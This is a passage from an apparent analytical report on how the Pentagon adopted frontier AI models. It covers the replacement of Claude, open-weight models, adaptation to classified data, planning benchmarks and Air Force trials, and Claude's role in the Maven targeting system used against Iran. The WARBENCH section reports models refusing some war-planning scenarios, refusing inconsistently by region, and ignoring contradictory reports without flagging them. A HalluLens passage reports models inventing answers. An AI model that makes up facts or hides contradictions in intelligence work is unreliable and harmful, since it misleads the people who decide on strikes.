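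In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to bring advanced AI to classified networks at Levels 6 and 7, according to Edwards: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Reflection, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes both model developers and companies that supply the chips and data centres to run the models. Oracle already had cloud regions for secret and top-secret work, so much of its approval and building work was finished before the agreement. The agreements removed the first obstacle, but the companies still had to install their products and get them approved. No published record gives release and installation dates for models at these levels, so outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon meets its own rule there.

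### What it cost to replace Claude

Anthropic went to court over the supply-chain risk designation it received because of its restrictions on military use. A California judge rejected the Pentagon's action in August 2026, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

The ban on Anthropic's products comes close to a natural experiment, because an armed force that relied on one frontier model had to replace it with others by a deadline, for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February and allowed six months for the change. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove the products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.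 Contractors also had to stop using them on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The deadline then moved from 2 to 29 September, because Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own order seven weeks later, on 21 May, though it ran to less than a page. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, and they had until 1 August just to find out where they used Claude. Breaking Defense, which obtained the memos, points out in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) that this was hard to establish, because software companies build on each other's products and a user may not know that an application relies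 on Claude. Much of the time therefore went on passing orders down and taking inventory, and a better replacement model would not have shortened either step.

In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

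If Michael was right, Palantir and the Pentagon changed the model inside their most important AI system in roughly four months, during a war. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still being used for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran the week before 5 October, when an official said the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". They also described Claude as embedded in Maven, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report. Both accounts could be true if most Maven users had switched while some functions still ran on Claude. Michael had reason to present the move as easy, and the BBC's sources, some of them contractors, spoke anonymously.

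The official statement came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, 39 days later than he had allowed. Even then, it was not entirely clear whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Asked in a CNBC interview on 20 November whether the Pentagon used it at all, Michael said it did not do so for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things that Anthropic refuses to do, which did not rule out other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

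A voluntary swap would take less time than those 220 days. Removing every trace of a product is harder than adding a better one, since an army that only wants an upgrade can leave the difficult last tenth of the work until later. The ban also came one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and commanders had little reason to give up a tool in the middle of a campaign. Some contractors may have waited to see whether the courts would cancel the order. Other conditions favoured a quick swap. The Pentagon had unusual authority and urgency, and it was replacing one general-purpose model with another on networks already built to run them. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

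The next swap should be much easier. Michael called relying on any single model a mistake, and by September Maven's users could compare ChatGPT with Grok. He said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no measurements. Hegseth's strategy also requires new AI systems to have open, documented connections, so that another company can replace one part without the main contractor's help. Where those connections exist and several models already have approval, changing the model could take days, plus the time the military takes to check that the new one works as well as the old one.

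### Open-weight models

Most of these delays come from the relationship between a military and a seller. A military can use an open-weight model without dealing with a seller, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A state can download the file, carry it on a disk into a building with no internet connection and run it there. The developer may attach a licence that forbids military use, but it cannot see or stop violations, and it cannot recall the copies if it changes its mind. Sanctions and supply-chain designations do not recover the copies either.

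The state still needs chips to run a large model and engineers who can install it without the company's help. Its security service may want to examine the model, particularly if a rival country trained it, because a developer could in principle train in behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. But the state decides how long this takes, and in a war it can skip the review.

The price is a somewhat older generation of capability, about three to seven months behind the frontier by the estimates of AISI and others. Whether such a lag matters depends on how quickly the leading country gets its own models into service. Suppose that a state uses open-weight models that trail by 5 months and needs 1 month to install them. The American lead in service, as opposed to the lead in the laboratory, is then

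lead in service = 5 + 1 − American access lag

When the American lag is zero, as it was for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the lead is six months. When the lag is five to eight months, as it was for Claude on classified networks in 2024, the United States ends up between one month ahead and two months behind, so the state with the weaker developers could have the newer capability on its secret networks. This calculation leaves out everything that follows installation, and months of lag are not a reliable measure of differences in usefulness. It still explains why the Pentagon cares about a 30-day target, since a country whose companies lead by only half a year can lose the whole lead in its own approval process.

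## Military data and the adaptation of models

A frontier model newly installed on a classified network can write code and summarise reports, but it was not trained on the files stored there. The conversion step after access is adaptation, which fits the model to military questions. How long this takes depends on what material the model lacks and whether the armed force holds it in a form that software can read.

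### What an installed model lacks

Developers train frontier models largely on published text, which leaves out the surveillance reports, battlefield assessments and sensor recordings that armed forces keep secret. A model may therefore explain well how radar works but lack reliable information about the range of a particular enemy radar.

A general-purpose model's knowledge also stops at a certain date. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, presented in May 2025, Johansson and Riihonen questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which ran on a model whose training data ended in October 2023. That delay hardly matters for a question about bridge-building, but an air-defence battery can move overnight, and a model on an isolated network cannot search the web for news of the move.

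Military users also need well-calibrated models, whose confidence matches their record. For example, about 80% of the answers such a model gives with 80% confidence are right. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up. Frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of its short factual questions, and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. The paper does not name the models, and newer ones may do better. The second figure is still worrying for intelligence work, because an analyst who asks about a missile that exists only in a mistaken report needs to learn that there is no record of it, and an invented account of its range would do harm.

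### Three remedies

An analyst might ask a model whether an enemy air-defence battery can reach a refuelling aircraft's planned route. To prepare a model for such questions, the armed force can use retrieval, train an existing model further, or build a specialised one.

With retrieval, software searches the network for relevant passages and adds them to the question. The model then answers from the combined text. The software would fetch yesterday's report on the battery's position and the page of a classified handbook that gives the missile's range. This requires no change to the model. A clerk can correct a fact by replacing a file, and the software can check the analyst's clearance before it fetches anything. Retrieval fails when the right report is on another network or uses an abbreviation that the search does not recognise.

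As of early 2026, commercial models on classified networks could read secret material but had not been trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Companies now sell platforms that connect these models to classified networks without exposing secrets. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage sells one to the Pentagon, told Fortune (2026) that the market was probably worth $2 billion.

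Further training, often called fine-tuning, uses military examples to change the weights of a copy of the model. It could teach the model the jargon of air defence, the format of a good report, and patterns from thousands of past cases, too many to fit into one question. It is a poor way to store the battery's position, which might be out of date before the training finished. The weights also have no clearance labels. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reports experts' concern that staff could extract names or other secrets they are not cleared to see, although a leak to the outside is unlikely on an isolated network.

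A specialised model is built for one kind of military work and is usually less capable outside it. Its makers may train it on military material from the start, or adapt an open-weight model until little of the general assistant remains. Such a model might calculate the battery's coverage over hilly ground and run on a laptop at an airfield with no outside connection.

| Remedy | What changes | Adding a new fact | When a better general model appears |
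|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The text that the model receives | Add or replace a file | Connect it to the same files and test it |
| Further training | The weights of a copy | Train again, or supply a file | Repeat the training |
| Specialised model | The whole model, often the hardware too | Train again, or supply a file | Keep the old model or rebuild it |

The last column shows much of the reason retrieval is appealing. Developers release better models every few months, so a team that spends five months on further training may end up with a tuned version of an old model that performs worse than the newest model does without tuning.

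### The state of the data

In 2024, the manager of the Army's Project Linchpin called its data scattered and unlabelled. The lack of labels was a serious obstacle because older AI learns to recognise a tank from thousands of images in which a person has marked the tank. A language model can read an unlabelled maintenance report, so for retrieval the lack of labels is a smaller problem than it was in 2024, even if nobody has organised the files since. Labels still matter for further training, which needs examples of good answers, and for tests, which need known correct answers.

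Military data is still scattered. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had no unified architecture to give frontier models the operational data they need. They add that the Pentagon often cannot legally train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts never secured the rights from the companies that built the systems. More capable models would not remove that obstacle. Kane and Chaudhry do not say how many systems are affected, and they are arguing for more money and attention to the problem. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a paper from South Korea, similarly describes existing systems for planning operations as fragmented and confined to single domains.

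Some military data is never saved. Steckler quotes the chief technology officer of an AI task force at the US Naval Surface Forces Command, who says the Navy captures "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. Most of what a ship's sensors pick up on a quiet day is probably worthless, but a ship that keeps almost nothing will also lose many of the valuable recordings, which are of rare events such as an unfamiliar radar or a pump about to fail. Drone vision also suffers from a shortage of images from the places where drones would fight.

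There may be little data to capture on a war between major powers. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator who co-founded the start-up Smack Technologies, argues in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that "there is no training set for World War Three". Simulations can produce millions of examples, but these reflect the designers' assumptions about the enemy. Steckler also cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data, so records from the first weeks of a war could mislead a model trained on them.

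### General models on military tasks

Johansson and Riihonen, at Tampere University in Finland, asked Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. It did well without any military-specific training, and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. Its proposals for wargames and real-time awareness were much weaker, and when they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave different answers for no apparent reason. They used a GPT-4-generation model and judged the results themselves, so the study is now mainly a lower bound on what general-purpose models can do. It suggests that these models have needed almost no adaptation for the simplest paperwork since at least 2025.

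Planning is a harder test. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with generic ones. They tested nine models in January and February 2026, giving each a full description of a situation and asking it to recommend a course of action.

Decision quality runs from 0 to 1 and combines points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing, and protecting one's own troops. The compliance score is the share of legally constrained decisions in which the model stayed within the laws of war. Military lawyers wrote the checklists for the legal scoring, and three language models applied the scoring rules. The table gives results for some of the models. Bits measure how precisely each weight is stored, so a 4-bit version takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one.

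| Model | Where it ran | Decision quality | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Data centre | 0.84 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Data centre | 0.79 | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Data centre | 0.77 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open weights) | Data centre | 0.69 | 79.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 16-bit | Laptop | 0.22 | 35.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 4-bit | Laptop | 0.12 | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16-bit | Laptop | 0.17 | 31.0% |
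| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Laptop | 0.10 | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues read the compression results as a warning against putting models on small hardware in the field. The warning is sound for these models, which were nearly useless before compression and dangerous after it. The models also took 17 to 31 seconds per decision, well over the researchers' 5-second limit for tactical use. But the researchers compressed only the three smallest models, with about 3 to 4 billion weights each. A model of that size takes up roughly 8 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it already fitted in their laptop's 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Engineers normally use compression to fit a larger model on the same hardware, and at 4 bits the laptop could hold one with more than 20 billion weights. The researchers did not test how well a compressed model of that size would perform.

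In a further test, the researchers removed part of each description. Claude's score fell only to 0.74 when 40% was missing, but to 0.52 at 60%. False information did more damage, and Claude scored 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the facts. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction, which a careful staff officer would have flagged.

The developers' safeguards also led GPT-5.4 Pro to refuse 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude 8.1%. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A headquarters could not rely on a planning model whose refusals vary by region, so the seller would have to change this behaviour in a military edition.

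The ranking of large models over small ones is probably reliable, because the differences are so great. The absolute scores are less reliable. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. They matched human experts' legal judgements 85 to 93% of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. The researchers removed scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but could apply the stricter of their two checks only to models with open weights, so the top scorers may have recognised some of the battles. The main results include no scores for human officers, and the test had no opponent that fought back against the plans.

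### Air Force trials of AI-written plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software and military staff wrote courses of action for the same problems. It claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made.

In the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools worked about 400 times as fast. Some of the plans would have failed. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and blamed them partly on the schedule, which gave developers two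 weeks to build their tools. Subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones, and checking ten plans uses up some of the time saved in writing them. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported that the machines created 30 times more options than the human teams, which does not match the ratio of ten plans to three. The general's account is more useful because he volunteered the failures.

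The third experiment, in September 2025, reversed the result on quality. People took about 19 minutes per plan, and the Air Force judged 48% of their plans viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, but the account gives no scores for the other tools. Because 97% is the best of several results, it may be partly due to luck. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team saw no hallucinations, but he warned about language models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms.

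Ohlund gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also put the people under time pressure. Real performance data is classified, and getting new software approved to use it might have taken months, so everyone worked with unclassified approximations. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. Weather was the general's example of what had gone wrong in the second trial, but it was not a main focus, and staff simulated its effects by hand.

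In the trial, people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers and their chances of success. The developers of the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and rewritten every narrative so that their software could process them. The published accounts do not identify the models behind the tools, so the trial cannot show how much general ability contributed. It does show that tools can produce good plans from a small, clean set of facts supplied with the question. An operational headquarters has far more data, spread over many systems, and somebody has to keep it clean every day.

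### Training on secrets, and models sold as military

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder. Companies would train a copy of the model inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to test the models' performance first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

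Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events hidden from the public. This is plausible for patterns, such as how a particular adversary behaves before an exercise. For single facts, retrieval works just as well with less risk. The reports contain no results from such training, so its benefit is still unproven.

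By September 2026, Vincent was describing the models newly available on GenAI.mil as "military-tuned", a label that suggests more than ChatGPT Mil contains. The Pentagon said it was "tailored to warfighter needs", but Vincent reported in August that the listed features were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant that users set up for a particular job. None of the office work ChatGPT Mil is meant for requires further training on military data. An official who uses the portal told Vincent that staff may no longer submit work they have not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn the skill, so staff there are having to adapt as much as the model.

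Open-weight models give the Pentagon more freedom to do its own training. Its May 2026 agreements for classified networks included one with Nvidia, whose Nemotron models outsiders can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Reflection AI, another open-model company that signed an agreement, had not yet released a model.

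### The case for models built for war

Several start-ups argue that tuning a general assistant is not enough. Smack Technologies raised $32 million to build what it calls a frontier lab for national security, with one set of products trained on military intelligence and operators' experience, and another for remote battlefields. Markoff says that models like Claude cannot work out which munitions, sensors and aircraft must be where, and at what second, in an operation with hundreds of linked tasks. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who runs webAI's public-sector division, told Defense One that military organisations want control over the model, the data and the hardware. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Army announced Project Aria, an effort with a similar aim, to develop AI models and tools for soldiers' operational problems.

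All of these companies profit if buyers believe that general models fall short. Markoff's point about scheduling is correct for a chatbot that answers from memory, but a frontier model can also write and run the kind of optimisation program that has scheduled airlines for decades. His more interesting claim is that military judgement is held by experienced people and is missing from doctrinal manuals. If he is right, a model cannot get that judgement by retrieving documents, and companies will have to pay veterans to write down or demonstrate what they know. Smack published no test results with its funding announcement to show how much this knowledge adds.

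The argument from connectivity is stronger. A unit cannot use a large model in a distant data centre if the enemy has jammed its link, and data centres can be targets themselves, as one of Amazon's in Bahrain was for Iran. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, says that a model "85% as capable" that runs at the front beats a better one that troops cannot reach, but he offers no measurement for the 85%. In WARBENCH, the large open models scored roughly four-fifths as high as Claude, but they ran in data centres. The models that ran on a laptop scored about a quarter as high. The start-ups have the best chance on narrow tasks, such as diagnosing engine faults, where further training might improve a small model. Williams says they are mostly adapting open models and are not trying to out-train OpenAI.

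### Better models and missing facts

Whether a better general model removes the need for adaptation depends on why answers go wrong. In a simple approximation, a model that cannot guess gives a correct answer only if the facts are within reach and it uses them properly:

chance of a correct answer = chance that the facts are available × chance that the model uses them correctly

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the facts are available for 60% of an analyst's questions and a model uses them correctly 80% of the time. It then answers 48% of the questions correctly. A much better model that uses the facts correctly 95% of the time would answer 57% correctly. Keeping the old model but connecting more databases, so that the facts are available for 90% of questions, would raise the figure to 72%. The two factors are not fully separate, because a better model can also find facts in messier files.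 Still, scarce data limits the share of questions answered correctly, here to 60%, and improving the model alone cannot raise that limit very far.

WARBENCH contains evidence on both factors. With the same complete description, the large general models did about four times as well as the small ones, although none of the models had been trained specially for the test, so general ability clearly matters a great deal. When facts were removed, the best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.52, but any planner would suffer part of that loss. Its trouble with contradictory reports looks easier to fix, since general training could improve how it weighs sources. Letting models reason at length before answering raised decision quality by only 0.02 on average. This suggests that more thought about the same facts helps little at this level, though the judges may also have been unable to recognise better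 plans.

Better models will therefore probably reduce the need for adaptation fastest where the facts are already written down and available on the network, as with policy, logistics and much intelligence reporting. They will reduce it less where the facts are in unrecorded sensor data, a contractor's database or somebody's head. The capability view is close to right about the first group of tasks, and the bottleneck view is close to right about the second.

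Any figure for how long adaptation takes is an estimate. Connecting an approved model to an office's well-organised files probably takes days to weeks, and replacing the model later takes less. Gathering scattered operational data for a first system could easily take a year in peacetime, most of it spent on permissions and contracts. Training on classified data may also be slow to start. Kane and Chaudhry put accreditation of a Pentagon-owned data centre at more than two years for classified or complex systems, and an engineer's security clearance at most of a year, although a company that already has both can start at once. In a war, commanders could waive much of the paperwork and operations would produce new data every day, but recordings that ships did not keep in peacetime would still be lost.

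## How a language model became part of a targeting system

A model that can read military files still has to be built into the software that the people who choose targets already use. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which incorporated Claude in late 2024. By then the project that produced Maven was more than seven years old, and most of what the integration required was already in place.

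### From drone video to a budgeted programme

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI to troops in combat. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington research organisation CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company's satellites took in a single day.

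In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes its early years. Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project day to day, had worked in Afghanistan with analogue records and software that he considered useless. He wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, and Google was at first a supplier. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir built a pilot version of the map over about six months, in competition with other companies.

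The first detection software went to a base in Somalia and did badly. It judged every frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled far too much. The analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood their work to tune it alongside them, and eventually the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had noticed. Manson says the technology was still "extremely shonky" for years afterwards. Training one detection algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, and the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine.

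The Maven Smart System, the platform that headquarters use today, grew out of the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University interviewed the people involved and watched one exercise. Her report, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), says the developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire. At least 21 companies took part. Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers and went abroad with them, and when soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse in changed weather, the developers improved it. The corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, measured progress by how efficiently his troops found and struck targets. When he left to lead Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, he took elements of Maven with him, according to the defence news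 outlet C4ISRNET.

As late as November 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken over Maven's imagery work, was still only looking to experiment with language models, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A year later, Palantir announced that it was bringing Claude to classified networks. In May 2025 the NGA's director said that Maven had 20,000 active users and was open to every service and combatant command, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS estimates about 80,000 users a year later, but that figure is extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

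On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the Smart System become a programme of record, an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Thousands of people had already been using the software for years on temporary and experimental funding, so fielding it took less time than the nine years from founding to formal adoption. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

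### From a sensor to a strike

Suppose that a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile. Maven handles the sighting roughly as follows:

1. Data feeds. The software collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 separate sources in 2024, by Manson's count.
2. Detection. Computer-vision models search the images for objects of interest and draw a yellow box around the truck. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
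3. Shared map. The software works out that the truck in the video, a radar track and an intercepted signal are probably the same object, and shows it once, on a map that all users share.
4. Matching. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. Approval. An officer selects the target and a weapon, and the request goes to whoever has the authority to order the strike.
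6. Assessment. Sensors film the result, analysts judge the damage, and the truck may go back on the list.

Cukor said in a March 2026 interview that before such software his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Much of the gain from the map therefore comes from making old systems exchange data and from agreed rules about what each item of data refers to, and little of it from machine intelligence in the usual sense.

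People still do much of the work around the software. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the planning process as the journalist Shashank Joshi describes it. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places the military may not strike, such as schools. Specialists choose munitions, lawyers advise the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for units. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy requires that a human select every target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is looser and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

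### What Claude added

Palantir supplies language models to Maven through software it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished company documents, lists several tools that run on it. One answers questions about documents that users upload. Another lets users set up assistants that can use a command's own information and software, and a third lets people who cannot program build small functions around a model. A fourth lets users search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is a slow and bureaucratic process.

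Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible responses. For example, after computer vision finds a truck, an analyst could ask a language model whether trucks of that kind usually move to the same valley before a launch.

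Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, makes the strongest claims about the combined system. In this account, commanders can ask for a list of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays press reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates, recommended weapons based partly on remaining stocks, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for strikes.

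These accounts describe the whole system, not Claude alone. Defense One calls Claude an add-on rather than a necessary component, because Maven was already combining data and assessing damage before it included a language model. In this account, Claude helps coordinate the other modules and gives users a simpler way to work with them, but does not recommend targets directly. That fits the published design better than crediting Claude with everything, since the coordinates come from sensors and the yellow boxes from computer vision. But if Klare is right about the ranking of targets, calling Claude an interface understates the change, because the order of a list influences what a busy headquarters strikes first.

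In August 2024, three months before Palantir announced the arrangement with Claude, C4ISRNET reported that the 18th Airborne Corps could hand over a target in under a minute. Claude could save little time on that step, so its contribution must lie mostly in the staff work around it: reading, sorting, drafting and making requests to the software.

### The numbers behind the gain

Three figures appear in almost every account of Maven, and each measures something different.

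The count of 179 data sources shows how broad the connections were at one command in one year. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly, but a press account from September 2026 gives it as "more than 150", probably because the two count differently. Neither figure measures how current or accurate the data is.

The second figure compares targeting cells, the teams that process targets for a headquarters. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. CSIS and The Decoder repeat the comparison, but she is the source for both. It comes from exercises, without enemy fire, and she published no data on what the corps measured. The count of 20 presumably excludes the company engineers and the people elsewhere who labelled images. Her interviews ended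 in February 2024, before Claude had arrived, so a frontier model on Maven did not contribute to any saving in staff.

The third figure, the rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000, comes from one anonymous official in Manson's book who worked for the NGA, the agency that produced Maven's computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind it, and writers disagree about what it counts. In Steckler's paper it is the number of targets processed, in CSIS's it is a gain in "targeting speed", and in the review of Manson's book it is the number of targets the United States identifies and hits.

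Taken at face value, computer vision and the platform multiplied capacity by at least 10, and Claude multiplied the result by 5:

100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000 targets a day

Claude added more targets per day than the platform did, but the platform saved more time per target. The platform added 900 targets a day through a tenfold gain, and Claude added 4,000 through a further fivefold gain. If the work on one target took 100 units of time before Maven, it took 10 after the first gain and 2 after the second, so the platform saved 90 units and Claude saved 8.

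The table also includes a case that never happened, in which a language model is used without the platform. The first row uses Cukor's percentages. The division of time in the other rows is invented, but the totals of 10 and 2 follow from the official's claim.

| | Getting the data | Analysis | Total | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven | 97 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Language model only, with instant analysis | 97 | 0 | 97 | 103 |
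| Platform and computer vision | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Platform, computer vision and language model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5,000 |

Even a perfect analyst would have raised the old system's output by only 3%, because most of the time went to other work, such as collecting information. Adding a model alone might have raised output more, since a good model could also have helped with some of the collecting, for example by summarising printouts, but the increase would hardly have been fivefold.

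Someone who holds the capability view can accept all this and still find the case encouraging, because a model not built for targeting quickly multiplied the output of a mature military system by five. If the official spoke during Manson's visit to the agency in June 2025, the gain came within about seven months of Palantir's announcement. At the latest, it came before her book was published in spring 2026, less than a year and a half after the announcement.

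The bottleneck view also fits these facts if the timeline starts in 2017. The model was added to a system that already had feeds, a map, security approvals and tens of thousands of trained or partly trained users. A state with an equally good model but none of these would be in the second row of the table.

Both readings are sound, and they apply to different armed forces. If a force already has such a platform, adapting a new language model for military use looks like it takes months the first time and probably less after that. A force without one must first build the platform, though probably faster than Maven's team did. That team worked before the military had cloud computing, which Manson thinks would make the job much easier today. It also lost its main supplier after a year and had to discover what was worth building. NATO allies can now use the American product instead. A rival with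 good engineers and orderly data, which knows that the design works, might manage in two or three years what took the Americans five to seven, but that is a guess, and war would change the timeline. Manson counts Ukraine as a turning point because the war there tested the software and gave its supporters evidence to argue for it.

### What limited the rate of strikes on Iran

The war with Iran was the first large test of the claimed capacity. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, by the White House's count.

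13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 targets a day

Over 38 days, the campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, or about 7% of the 5,000 a day claimed for Maven. If the first day accounts for 1,000 of them, the average over the other 37 days was about 324. At the claimed rate, Maven could have processed every target of the campaign in less than three days. Even the first day's total was roughly what the official credited to computer vision alone.

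CSIS presents the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The comparison is doubtful, because planners can spend weeks or months preparing targets for an opening attack, so the daily processing rate doesn't limit how many they have ready. Manson, who confirmed from her own reporting that Central Command was using both Maven and Claude, said that the 1,000 targets don't "have to be because of AI".

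No public study shows what held the rate down. Limited weapons and aircraft are the obvious candidates. A target may need more than one missile, crews have to rest, and if Maven did consider remaining stocks when it recommended munitions, someone thought they might run short. There may also have been too few worthwhile targets. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 in the defence industry, and Iran does not have 190,000 sites of that kind. Human review takes time as well, and political leaders may have wanted a slower campaign. The rate fell after the first day, which suggests the software was not the limit, since it presumably did not get slower. A shrinking target list or shrinking stocks could explain the fall.

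Part of the difference may also come from what counts as a decision. The Army's stated goal for Maven is 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one. If the official's 5,000 included dismissals, there would be many fewer strikes than that even with unlimited bombs.

In a long bombing campaign, then, the extra speed probably let fewer people do the work and shortened the time between finding a moving target and firing at it, rather than increasing the number of strikes per day. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, stressed making decisions faster than the enemy could react. Speed also let planners finish a very large opening target list, which included a school, at short notice.

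### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

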